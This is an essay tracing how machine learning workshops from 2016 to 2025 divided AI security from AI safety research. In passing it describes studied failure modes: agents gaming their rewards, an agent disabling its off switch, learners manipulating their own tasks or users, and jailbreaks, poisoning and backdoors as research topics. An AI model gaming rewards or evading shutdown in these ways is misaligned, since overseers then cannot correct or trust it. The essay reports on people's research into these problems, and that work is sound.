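In 2019, four Berkeley researchers continued the work on speech with a paper on targeted attacks against audio systems whose inner workings the attacker could not see, an extension that Carlini and Wagner had predicted. By 2020, most of the papers were about a subject that the founders had listed last.

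The 2019 meeting was smaller, with about 105 people, but was again the largest of the symposium's workshops, according to IEEE's *SPW2019 Report* (2019). The second largest, with 53 people, was SafeThings, a new workshop on the "Internet of Safe Things". Security researchers at the symposium were therefore willing to organise around the word "safe", at least for connected devices.

Wieland Brendel of the Tübingen AI Center came closest to the safety workshops' concerns in a keynote at the 2020 meeting. Brendel connected adversarial examples to a much larger class of failures in which a model learns a shortcut. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Ordinary tests rarely expose the shortcut, because the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Brendel treated an adversarial example as one kind of unfamiliar input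 among many, as the organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had done. The talk did not lead to a new topic in the next year's call.

### What "trustworthy" covered

The organisers began using the broader word "trustworthy" in 2021. The programme in IEEE's *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2021) includes a panel called "Beyond deep learning security, what is needed to make ML trustworthy?" Safety research was relevant to that question, but the organisers labelled it a privacy panel. One of the four speakers was Kamalika Chaudhuri, who had spoken about privacy at the NIPS security workshop in 2017.

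The 2021 keynotes were also about attackers. Sadia Afroz, of the International Computer Science Institute and Avast, reported that academic attacks aimed only at a machine learning model failed to get past real antivirus products. Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich spoke about proving mathematically that certain attacks on a neural network cannot succeed. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's rule for testing defences, such a proof does not depend on the tester's skill.

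IEEE's programme for the 2022 workshop lists two hour-long panels, one on the "promises and challenges of Security in Trustworthy AI" and the other on those of privacy. David Wagner and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a co-author of *BadNets*, were among the five speakers on security. Carlini, Neil Gong, Yuan Tian and Florian Tramèr discussed privacy.

Carlini also gave the opening keynote, on what an attacker can and cannot do by poisoning training data. In the afternoon, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University gave a keynote on collaborative AI for cyber defence. The two talks matched the two halves of the call, which covered attacks on models and the use of models to protect computer networks. The papers included work on misleading deepfake detectors and on designing neural networks that are harder to fool.

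Safety and alignment do not appear in the 2022 call or programme. The speakers may have raised them during the panels, since a panel's title reveals little about the discussion. But the organisers used "trustworthy" only for security and privacy, though the word could easily include accidents and wrong objectives. For example, a car that misreads a snowy stop sign is not trustworthy in the everyday sense, but neither panel had an obvious place for discussing it.

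### After the change of name

The organisers renamed the meeting the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop in 2023. They had run a privacy session as early as 2019, so the new name mostly reflected what the programme already covered. The call in IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023) adds interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, which also interested many safety researchers.

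A safety organisation did take part that year, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety joined Wagner and Eric Wong on a panel about security in generative AI. Wong's keynote was on adversarial prompting, which means writing requests that get around the safeguards on a model's output. In another keynote, Lorenzo Cavallaro of University College London discussed distribution shift and adversarial attacks as two reasons why a malware detector that does well in tests may perform poorly in use.

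The programme of IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024) includes a paper with "safety" in its title, "Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks", though the title still refers to attacks. In a keynote at the same meeting, "We are not prepared", Carlini argued that researchers had made much more progress on attacks than on defences in the decade since the first adversarial examples for deep learning. Carlini complained that leading conferences, including the workshop's own host, still accepted defences that were obviously wrong.

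The call for papers for IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025) covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and the security of AI agents. Its "other topics" include toxicity, ethics, fairness, deepfakes and copyright, but not safety or alignment. AISec's organisers had included a line on safety the year before. A paper on toxic answers from a language model could have been submitted to either workshop, but a paper on reward hacking did not clearly fit the IEEE call unless it also dealt with security or privacy.

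The Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop's 2025 call may be its last. The workshop is not on IEEE's list of symposium workshops for 2026, although a newer workshop on secure AI agents is.

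## Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019

In May 2019, a group of machine learning researchers held a one-day safety workshop at ICLR in New Orleans and invited security researchers. The workshop was called Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance. In the call for papers, the organisers named five fields they hoped to bring together: reinforcement learning, formal verification, value alignment, fairness and security. The IEEE security workshop, by contrast, never included accidents or wrong objectives among its topics.

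Four of the eight organisers listed on ICLR's *SafeML2019* page worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of them was Viktoriya Krakovna, who had picked out the long-term safety papers at NIPS 2016. Another organiser, Adrian Weller, had helped organise all three meetings of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that a main goal was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety.

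### Specification, robustness and assurance

The organisers sorted safety research into three areas. The topics below are from Krakovna's report, and the call lists the same ones except preference learning.

| Area | Meaning | Topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand perturbations | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
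| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

A self-driving car has a robustness problem if it misreads a snow-covered stop sign, which falls under adaptation, or if it is fooled by a sticker, which falls under worst-case robustness. If its designers rewarded it only for speed, it has a specification problem. Assurance concerns whether engineers could have found any of these problems before the car was on the road, and whether they could still stop it afterwards.

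ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* abstract covered security matters under two topics, worst-case robustness and assurance. Under the first, the organisers asked how to train systems that "never perform extremely poorly, even in the worst case". Under the second, they put privacy next to interruptibility and asked how to keep a trained system from revealing sensitive information about people in its training data. A security researcher would have kept robustness and privacy together, since both usually involve an attacker. The organisers were classifying the properties a good system should have, so it did not matter to them whether an attacker or natural conditions caused the worst case. Their topics do not mention adversarial examples, data poisoning or backdoors.

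### Where the scheme came from

ICLR credits the three areas to Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who set them out in a 2018 DeepMind blog post. An earlier DeepMind scheme, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), had only two areas. The paper illustrates eight safety problems with nine small test worlds, each a grid of cells in which a software agent moves around and learns from rewards. Ortega and Krakovna were among its co-authors.

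In each world, the agent learns from a reward function R, while a hidden performance function R\* measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues called a world a robustness problem if R = R\* and a specification problem if the two differ.

In one specification problem, the agent is meant to sail a boat around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one tile. R\* measures only progress around the track, so an agent that does this can get a high reward but a low score on R\*.

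Attackers were classified under robustness. In the friend-or-foe world, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. A friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. A foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open, so the agent does best by choosing at random. The foe has a goal and a method, like the attacker in a threat model, but the world counts as a robustness problem because its reward function is correct, not because the foe is hostile. A world in which a bridge over lava moves by one cell between training and testing is a robustness problem for the same reason.

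"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) left out interpretability and scalable oversight because they were hard to turn into gridworlds. By 2019, interpretability and interruptibility were both classed under assurance. The 2017 paper had treated interruptibility as a specification problem because an agent can reach its goal more often by pressing a button that disables its off switch, and the reward function rewards it for doing so.

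The three areas soon spread beyond the workshop. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, used them and explicitly put "responding to adversarial inputs" under robustness. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI safety problems the same way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) retests the gridworlds on language models and still places the foe under robustness, although a four-part scheme for safety research had existed since 2021.

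### What researchers submitted

About 100 people attended, and the organisers accepted 35 papers. Krakovna counted them by subject:

| Subject | Accepted papers |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Papers on adversarial examples therefore made up 40% of the programme, although the organisers' list of topics did not include the subject. Reviewers' preferences do not explain this, because half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, close to their share of the near-term papers accepted (14 of 30, or 47%). The reviewers were also a mixed group, including Nicholas Carlini and Anish Athalye, who were known for breaking defences, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

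The likelier explanation is that many more people were working on adversarial examples than on anything else in the call. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) had already singled out security among the interesting papers at that year's conference. In a talk at the main 2019 conference, Goodfellow said that until about 2013 most researchers shared the goal of getting machine learning to work at all. Once supervised learning worked, they spread out into new problems, including security and privacy.

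The workshop also had no published proceedings and allowed authors to submit the same work elsewhere, so anyone with a paper on adversarial examples under review at a conference could submit it to the workshop too.

The organisers had more control over the talks, and gave each of the three areas one invited talk and one talk on a submitted paper. Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about value alignment, Ian Goodfellow about defences against adversarial examples, and Cynthia Rudin about interpretability, which Rudin argued need not reduce accuracy. Even so, the submitted paper they chose for assurance was about adversarial training.

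### A learner that changes its own task

David Krueger gave the submitted talk on specification, which was about systems that make their own tasks easier. Krakovna's example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could wake the owner early in the morning, when the answer is easier to guess.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with a guessing game in a later version of the paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In each round the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for that round is 0 for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round.

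Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Guessing 0 for both then gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. If a learner always guesses 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second, its average loss is about 0 + 1.25 once the trick takes effect. It lowers its total loss by predicting the second number less accurately.

Ordinary training did not produce this trick, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current loss and the trick's benefit comes a round later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This sometimes produced learners that used the trick, although the loss function had not changed. Population-based training compares learners after several rounds, by which time the benefit has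 appeared.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the game, so that none benefited from its own interference. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where a learner could also gain by changing its users' interests or driving some users away.

### Between imitation and maximising

Ryan Carey's paper, another of the five on alignment, examines a compromise between imitating people and maximising a stated reward. A "quantilizer" ranks human demonstrations by that reward and imitates only those in the top fraction q. If q = 1, it imitates all of them. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the demonstrated action with the highest reward.

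Let D(a) be the share of demonstrations that use action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If people do something once in 1,000 attempts, for instance, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100. Now let I(a) ≤ 0 be the harm that the stated reward leaves out, and suppose it averages no worse than −k in the demonstrations. Then

Σ Q(a) · I(a) ≥ Σ (D(a)/q) · I(a) ≥ −k/q.

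The average hidden harm is therefore at most k/q, however badly the designers chose the stated reward. This guarantee assumes that I is never positive.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three games with flawed rewards. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true scores than the ordinary agents in all three games.

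Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The strictest one, with q = 0.01, did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Krakovna summarizes them as beating imitation on every task, and Carey's abstract also suggests a clearer win than the results support. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, which was not where the method did best.

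### Adversarial training and readable gradients

The assurance paper, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019), is about image classifiers. Researchers can turn the gradient that attackers follow into a picture of which pixels matter most to a network. Other researchers had noticed that these pictures look more meaningful to people after adversarial training, and Kim and colleagues wanted to know why.

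One workshop paper trained networks against attacks of different strengths on three standard image datasets, then used an image generator to estimate how far each adversarial example was from natural images. Adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks were closer to natural images than those made for ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. The gradients of adversarially trained networks also looked more natural, because an attacker changes the image in the direction of the gradient.

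A picture of a network's gradients can look convincing and still misrepresent how the network makes its decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, starting with those the gradient ranked as most important, and retrained a network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the retrained network's accuracy should fall sharply. By this measure, training against stronger attacks generally gave more informative gradients, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

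Kim and colleagues did not have to work out what a classifier's designers wanted, because every picture came with a correct label. Krueger and Carey studied what happens when a system's score differs from what its designers wanted, and each had to build new tasks to do so. Researchers could start work on adversarial examples with existing data and attacks, which probably also helps explain why there were so many more papers on that topic.

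### What the panels said

One of the workshop's two panels was about overlaps between areas of safety research. According to ICLR's *Panel* (2019), the members were Rudin, Hadfield-Menell, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Silvia Chiappa and Catherine Olsson, whom the organisers had invited as a specialist in machine learning security. The panel's main conclusion, Krakovna reported, was that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem.

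The panel also discussed how adversarial robustness could contribute to value alignment, since a system that games its reward can be seen as finding adversarial examples for its reward function. Goodfellow had made a similar argument at the alignment workshop in 2017. But the panel also heard a warning that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough for alignment, even when the near-term and long-term problems look alike.

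In the boat race, the boat earns reward without making the progress that the reward was meant to measure, much as an attacker finds a picture that gets the wrong label. However, the reward function is a fixed rule that gives 3 points per tile. Adversarial training cannot improve it because it contains no neural network to train, so a designer has to notice the mistake and rewrite the rule. The comparison with adversarial examples is more useful when the reward is a learned model, because engineers can retrain it on cases where its scores are too high.

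The second panel, on research priorities, recommended testing value alignment in more complex environments, for example by having an agent build new structures in the game Minecraft without touching the existing ones. The panel also wanted social scientists to contribute more to definitions of fairness, and recommended improving cybersecurity and studying adversarial examples under realistic threat models. Goodfellow, who was on the panel, had argued for studying adversarial examples this way in the robustness talk.

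### Goodfellow on repeated mistakes

At the workshop, Goodfellow encouraged researchers to consider threat models beyond small changes to an existing image. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explains the reasoning in terms of two standard assumptions: that test data follow the same distribution as the training data, and that each example is independent of the others. Most work on adversarial examples drops the first assumption but keeps the second. A real attacker can violate both by finding one mistake the model makes and exploiting it repeatedly.

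This attack does not require altering a picture at all. If a classifier has an error rate r on ordinary pictures, an attacker who submits them one at a time will need about 1/r attempts to find a mistake, and can then resubmit that picture for the rest of the m attempts. The error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and causes errors on the other 9,950. To keep the error rate under attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Adversarial training generally doesn't lower the ordinary error rate and often raises it, as Kim and colleagues also found.

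How realistic this is depends on the setting. Goodfellow gave the example of an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. An intruder who cannot first practise on a copy of the system risks arrest with each failed attempt. Someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts and keep the one that passes.

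Goodfellow argued that any model that stays fixed after release will be a "sitting duck", and wanted models that keep changing while in use. As a deliberately simple example, a classifier could refuse to label any picture it has seen before, which would stop an attacker from reusing a mistake. The defence fails if the attacker has a copy of the model and can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. It could also refuse to serve honest users, such as when two people submit the same email to a spam filter.

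Repeating one mistake is more like reward gaming than changing a few pixels is. The boat in the gridworld finds one tile that gives a reward and keeps returning to it. But Goodfellow's simple defence would work badly there. If the reward function gave no reward for the same tile twice, the boat would gain nothing by going back and forth, but a boat following the course as intended would also earn nothing on its second lap.

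### Safety engineering at AAAI and IJCAI

Goodfellow had given another talk that January, "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety", at SafeAI, a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Honolulu. Many of the workshop's participants used "safety" in a third sense, which comes from the engineers who certify aircraft, cars and industrial machinery. These engineers have to show that a machine's risks are acceptably low before it goes into use.

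The organisers of AAAI's *SafeAI 2019* workshop wanted to consider AI and safety engineering together with ethical and legal issues. They came from four European research institutions and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Their 18 topics included reward hacking, side effects, scalable oversight and the safety of artificial general intelligence, which are familiar from the alignment literature. Other topics would not have fit at ICLR, such as safety standards and certification, legal liability, and experience with safety-critical systems in factories, cars and hospitals. Mario Gleirscher, a visiting researcher in high-integrity systems at the University of York, forwarded the workshop's call to a mailing list on system safety.

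The programme published by CSER has 22 papers. One session was on automated driving and included "How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?" An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive itself. An engineer can use it to deal with the snow-covered stop sign in a different way. If the domain excludes snow, the car does not need to read the sign, but it must detect the snow and hand over control or stop. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs evidence that the car reads such signs reliably enough.

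At ICLR, "assurance" meant monitoring, understanding and controlling a system, whereas safety engineers usually use it to mean giving justified confidence, backed by documents and tests, that a system meets its requirements. One SafeAI paper was called "Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning", and Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a keynote on "Assured Autonomy". An interpretability paper such as Kim's might supply part of the evidence, but a certifier would also want to know how accurate the gradient has to be and who checked it.

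Four of the five SafeAI organisers also helped run the AISafety workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Macao in August 2019. In the call for *AISafety 2019*, they said that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering were "inadequate" for learning systems that act in the physical world with increasing autonomy. They kept most of the SafeAI topics and gave the second day to a project to map the field. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists an invited talk by John McDermid and colleagues on a framework for the safety assurance of autonomous systems.

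Both workshops published proceedings, unlike the one at ICLR. The SafeAI volume, CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), has a session on adversarial machine learning, although the call for papers had not listed attacks as a topic. Judging by their titles, six of the 22 papers were about attacks on learning systems or about keeping data private. A team from IBM Research won the best paper award for a method of detecting backdoors in neural networks.

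## Security workshops at machine learning conferences, and the 2021 attempt to include safety

Several organisers of the 2017 NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security also held security workshops at NeurIPS in 2018, ICML in 2019 and ICLR in 2020. Nicolas Papernot helped organise all of them, and Florian Tramèr joined in 2018. In 2021 a mostly new team at ICLR put "safety" beside "security" in the workshop's title and tried to bring in safety researchers.

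| Workshop | Organisers | Scope | Safety in the organisers' description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security in Machine Learning, NeurIPS 2018 | Papernot, Jacob Steinhardt, Matt Fredrikson, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Tramèr | Attacks and misuse | None |
| Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, ICML 2019 | Papernot, Tramèr, Bo Li, Dan Boneh, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Percy Liang, Patrick McDaniel, Steinhardt, Dawn Song | Attacks, privacy and misuse | "Public safety", in passing |
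| Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 | Papernot, Tramèr, Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini, Shibani Santurkar | Attacks, privacy, fairness and ethics | None |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR 2021 | Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein, Song | Attacks, verification, interpretability and AI safety | In the title and two of seven topics |

### Attacks and privacy, 2018 and 2019

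The 2018 organisers were interested in data poisoning, adversarial examples and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. In *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, Papernot, Steinhardt and colleagues gave three reasons why researchers still understood these weaknesses poorly. Engineers had designed learning algorithms for benign settings, where test data resemble training data; theorists had few tools for analysing how well a model handles new data; and models gave no reliable estimate of their own confidence.

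"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had attributed accidents to much the same causes, but Papernot and colleagues wrote only about attacks and misuse. They planned invited talks connecting security with accountability, formal verification and the social side of misuse, but did not mention safety.

The ICML workshop in June 2019 had ten organisers and a longer list of topics. According to ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019), the organisers wanted researchers to agree on a rigorous way to describe attacks on learning systems. Their 12 topics included model stealing, exploitable bugs, differential privacy and the detection of fake accounts. They still called attacks on a finished model "exploratory" and attacks on training "causative", the terms Barreno and colleagues used in 2006. They mentioned public safety only as something that manipulation and misuse could endanger.

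Researchers presented 33 posters, and none of the titles mentions safety, alignment or reward hacking. The poster closest to the alignment researchers' interests was probably "Adversarial Policies", by Adam Gleave, Stuart Russell and others, who also gave a talk on it. Their attacker controls a second agent in the same simulated world as a trained agent and learns to behave in ways that make the trained agent fail, but it cannot directly alter what that agent sees. Russell had co-written the paper on off switches at the 2016 reliability workshop.

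At ICML 2019, a workshop called Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning ran at the same time as the security workshop, in another hall (ICML, 2019). It gave researchers a place to discuss unfamiliar inputs that didn't come from an attacker. Its organisers included Dan Hendrycks, Justin Gilmer and Thomas Dietterich, who had helped start Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Attendees had to choose between two subjects that a single call for papers had covered in 2016.

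### Trustworthy without safety, 2020

In the call for ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), the organisers complained that much of the work in their own field concentrated on problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to real threats. Their main example was the standard limit on adversarial examples, ‖d‖ ≤ ε, which they called a "toy" problem that nobody had solved. They asked for work on systems that people actually attack, such as malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants.

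The organisers also suggested two ways to make defence easier. A deployed classifier could remember earlier inputs, as in Goodfellow's example of a classifier that refuses to label the same picture twice. It could also fail gracefully, by answering "don't know" or narrowing the label to "either cat or dog". A car that narrowed a sign to "stop or speed limit" could slow down whether a sticker or snow caused the uncertainty. Safety researchers had been asking for this kind of caution since 2016, but the organisers presented it only as a defence against attackers.

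The organisers' most original proposal was to treat a model's owner as the adversary. Most work on fairness and ethics assumed that the owner would cooperate, but an owner may have no incentive to. The organisers invited researchers to improve fairness "from the outside", for example by changing the data the model receives. They also wanted "friendly" uses of attacks, such as protecting people from systems that invade their privacy.

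The 2020 organisers described a conflict that alignment researchers would recognise, in which a system serves its owner well while harming its users or society. Much of the alignment literature, however, is about systems that pursue something their owners never wanted. A car company that deliberately rewards speed over safety would fit the 2020 call, but one that does so by mistake, which is the central case for alignment, did not clearly fit.

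ICLR lists 16 accepted papers. Two were about fairness, one was about privacy, one was "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning", and the other 12 were about attacks or robustness. One of those 12 was about image corruptions, which need no attacker. The organisers wrote that generalisation, memorisation, adversarial examples and bias could all be seen as questions about how unstable models are. They did not include distribution shift, though it would have fitted easily into that list.

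### A list of related workshops

Later organisers in the same field saw these meetings as a series. TSRML, the NeurIPS 2022 workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, listed 11 related workshops on its website. Five have "security" in their titles: AISec and the workshops at NIPS 2017, ICML 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICLR 2021. Another five have "adversarial" in theirs, and the last was about formal verification.

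The list omits Safe Machine Learning, held at ICLR in 2019, and Aligned Artificial Intelligence, held at NIPS the day after the security workshop that the list includes. It also omits Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. The organisers of an ICLR 2023 workshop on backdoors reused seven of the 11 entries and added TSRML itself, but also omitted all three.

These omissions are weaker evidence than they look. TSRML's organisers also left out the 2018 NeurIPS security workshop and the IEEE Deep Learning and Security Workshop, so they may have listed only the meetings they remembered or had attended. They were also looking for overlap with their own subject, and explained in TSRML (2022) that some of their topics overlapped with workshops on adversarial robustness, which lacked a central theme of social responsibility. They probably didn't mean to exclude safety, but the related meetings that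 came to mind were about attacks.

### How the 2021 organisers defined safety

The 2021 workshop, held online on 7 May, is the only one on the list with "safety" in its title. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues distinguished a security community, which studied "worst-case attacks" and defences against them, from a safety community, which studied constraints that a safe system should satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians.

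These definitions can be written as formulas. For a classifier f, a security researcher wants to keep the worst loss small:

max ℓ(f(x + d), y) over every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

For a car that moves through a series of situations s₁, s₂ and so on, let g(s) be positive if the car has hit someone and zero otherwise. A safety researcher wants

g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t.

The first formula describes a cause of failure and the second describes an outcome to avoid, so they are compatible. For example, a car could violate the constraint that it must stop at every stop sign because snow or a sticker made it misread a sign, or because its designers rewarded only speed. A researcher could combine the formulas by requiring g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t for every change d that an attacker can make to the car's camera images. This would have been an obvious subject for a workshop meant to connect the two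 communities.

Treating safety as a constraint covers only part of what safety researchers had been discussing since 2016. It works well for safe exploration but does little to address reward hacking or value alignment, because it depends on someone having already written down the right constraint. A designer who chose the wrong reward can also choose the wrong constraint. For example, a car whose only requirement is never to hit a pedestrian could meet it by staying parked.

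The call for papers was broader than the definition. Three of its seven topics covered attacks, defences and the theory behind them. Two more, formal verification and interpretability, could be relevant to either community. The other two were "AI safety for real-world deployment" and "Futuristic concerns about AI safety". The organisers did not explain "futuristic", but by using the word they at least invited work on long-term risks, which the calls for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had left mostly implicit.

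### Was it the first attempt?

Chen and colleagues wrote that the workshop "makes the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities". If the communities are security and safety, the claim is wrong, because such attempts had begun about five years earlier. In April 2016, the organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild put adversarial inputs, distribution shift and uncertain objectives in one call. For their second meeting, they invited people from security by name and had speakers on both subjects. In 2019, the organisers of Safe Machine Learning also listed security among the five fields they wanted to bring together.

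The earlier organisers had started from reliability or safety and included attackers as one source of failure. The 2021 workshop gave security and safety equal place in its title, and two of its organisers, Li and Song, had helped run security workshops in 2017 and 2019. This may well have been the first time people from the security series invited safety researchers to a joint meeting. None of the workshop's seven organisers had helped organise Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, so they may not have known how much it had covered.

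The organisers may not have meant "first" very seriously. They wrote on the workshop's website only that they aimed to bridge the gap (ICLR, 2021). TSRML's organisers then reused much of the text in 2022, including the opening sentence about the great success of machine learning. They too announced a "first attempt", this time at connecting machine learning researchers with people who worked on security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory. The 2020 workshop, which they listed themselves, had already tried to bring together all of these except game theory, so the phrase seems to have been part of a template by then.

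### Counting the 50 papers

Chen and colleagues list 50 papers, which the table classifies mainly from their titles. A paper counts as security if it concerns an attack, a defence or the protection of data or models. It counts as safety if it concerns how an agent should behave, or how often the agent will fail badly, with no attacker involved. The rest are under "other".

| Subject | Papers | Share |
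| --- | --- | --- |
| Security: adversarial examples | 25 | 50% |
| Security: poisoning, backdoors and malicious participants in shared training | 13 | 26% |
| Security: privacy and ownership of models | 3 | 6% |
| Safety: safe or moral behaviour of agents | 4 | 8% |
| Other | 5 | 10% |

Security therefore accounts for 41 of the 50 papers. Some of the sorting is debatable. Five titles in the first row mention robustness but not an attacker, and they count as work on adversarial examples because "robustness" usually meant robustness to those at such workshops. Moving all five to "other" would still leave security with 36 papers, or 72%.

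The safety count could also be higher. The five "other" papers were about confidence on unfamiliar data, anomaly detection, explanations of a model's uncertainty, faster verification and finding hidden rules about settings in code. The organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild would have welcomed most of these. Counting all five as safety gives nine papers, or 18%. At the 2019 ICLR safety workshop, long-term safety, value alignment and safe reinforcement learning together made up 23% of the papers, even without those on interpretability and verification.

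The four safety papers were "Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance", "Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method", "Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling" and "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents". The policy evaluation paper counts as safety work because its method estimates how often an agent will suffer rare but serious failures. None of the four titles mentions an attacker, so the programme apparently included no work on satisfying a safety constraint under attack.

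Organisers also co-wrote three of these papers. Zhao co-wrote the papers on model-based learning and policy evaluation, and Li and Song co-wrote the one on moral scenarios with Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Andy Zou. Organisers often present their own groups' work at workshops, and Goldstein co-wrote at least three of the papers on poisoning. But there were so few safety papers that only one, by Yoshihiro Okawa of Fujitsu and colleagues, came from outside the organisers' circle. Either the invitation had reached very few of the people it was meant for, or they had not been persuaded by it.

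### A paper on tampering and a paper on safety

The best paper award went to "Ditto", by Tian Li, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, which is about federated learning, in which participants train a shared model but keep their own data. A malicious participant can send harmful updates that spoil the model for everyone. Ditto gives each participant k a personal model vₖ as well as the shared model w. The participant chooses vₖ to minimise

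Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²,

where Fₖ is the loss on the participant's own data. The number λ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled towards the shared one.

Suppose a model has a single parameter. An honest participant's data suggest a value of 2, with Fₖ(v) = ½(v − 2)², but tampering has pushed the shared value to 10. The best personal value is then (2 + 10λ)/(1 + λ), which is 8 when λ = 3 and 4 when λ = ⅓. A small λ therefore protects the participant from most of the tampering, but it also gives up most of the benefit of training together, which matters if everyone is honest and the participant has little data. The method is called fair because it aims for similar accuracy across participants, including those with unusual data.

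The paper by Zuxin Liu, Zhao and colleagues on safe model-based learning is a good example of safety as a constraint. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, but does not know in advance how its actions affect its surroundings or what counts as a hazard. It trains several neural networks to predict the results of its actions, and learns from experience which situations break the rules. It then plans in five steps:

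1. Draw many random sequences of actions.
2. Use the networks to estimate the reward and the cost of each sequence, taking the highest cost that any of the networks predicts.
3. Discard sequences whose cost is above the limit. If too few remain, use those with the lowest cost.
4. Keep the remaining sequences with the highest reward, draw new sequences similar to them, and repeat.
5. Carry out the first action of the final plan, then plan again.

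Taking the highest cost in step 2 makes the robot more careful. Suppose the cost limit is 1, and three networks predict costs of 0, 0 and 2 for a short route but all predict 0 for a longer one. The short route's average cost is about 0.67, which is under the limit, but its highest predicted cost is 2, so the robot takes the longer route.

The paper's method is a worst-case calculation, like those in security, but no attacker chooses the worst case. It takes the maximum over the networks' disagreements, which are likely to be large in unfamiliar places. If all three networks had the same blind spot, they would all predict a cost of 0 and the robot would go ahead. An attacker would look for such a blind spot, so the method could prevent many accidents and still fail the test that Carlini and Wagner proposed for defences.

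### Speakers, awards and money

The organisers invited nine speakers, including the security researchers David Wagner, Alina Oprea and Ben Zhao, and Aleksander Madry, Zico Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan, who were known for work on robustness. Raquel Urtasun's work on self-driving cars was the closest to the pedestrian example. None of the nine was mainly an alignment researcher. Catherine Olsson, who had represented machine learning security on a panel at the 2019 safety workshop, joined one of the two panels.

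The awards give no sign that the organisers looked down on safety papers. Both paper prizes went to security work, including an honourable mention for RobustBench, a standard benchmark for defences against adversarial examples. But three of the 25 travel awards went to researchers on the four safety papers, a higher rate than for the rest of the programme. The larger problem was probably that so few safety researchers submitted papers.

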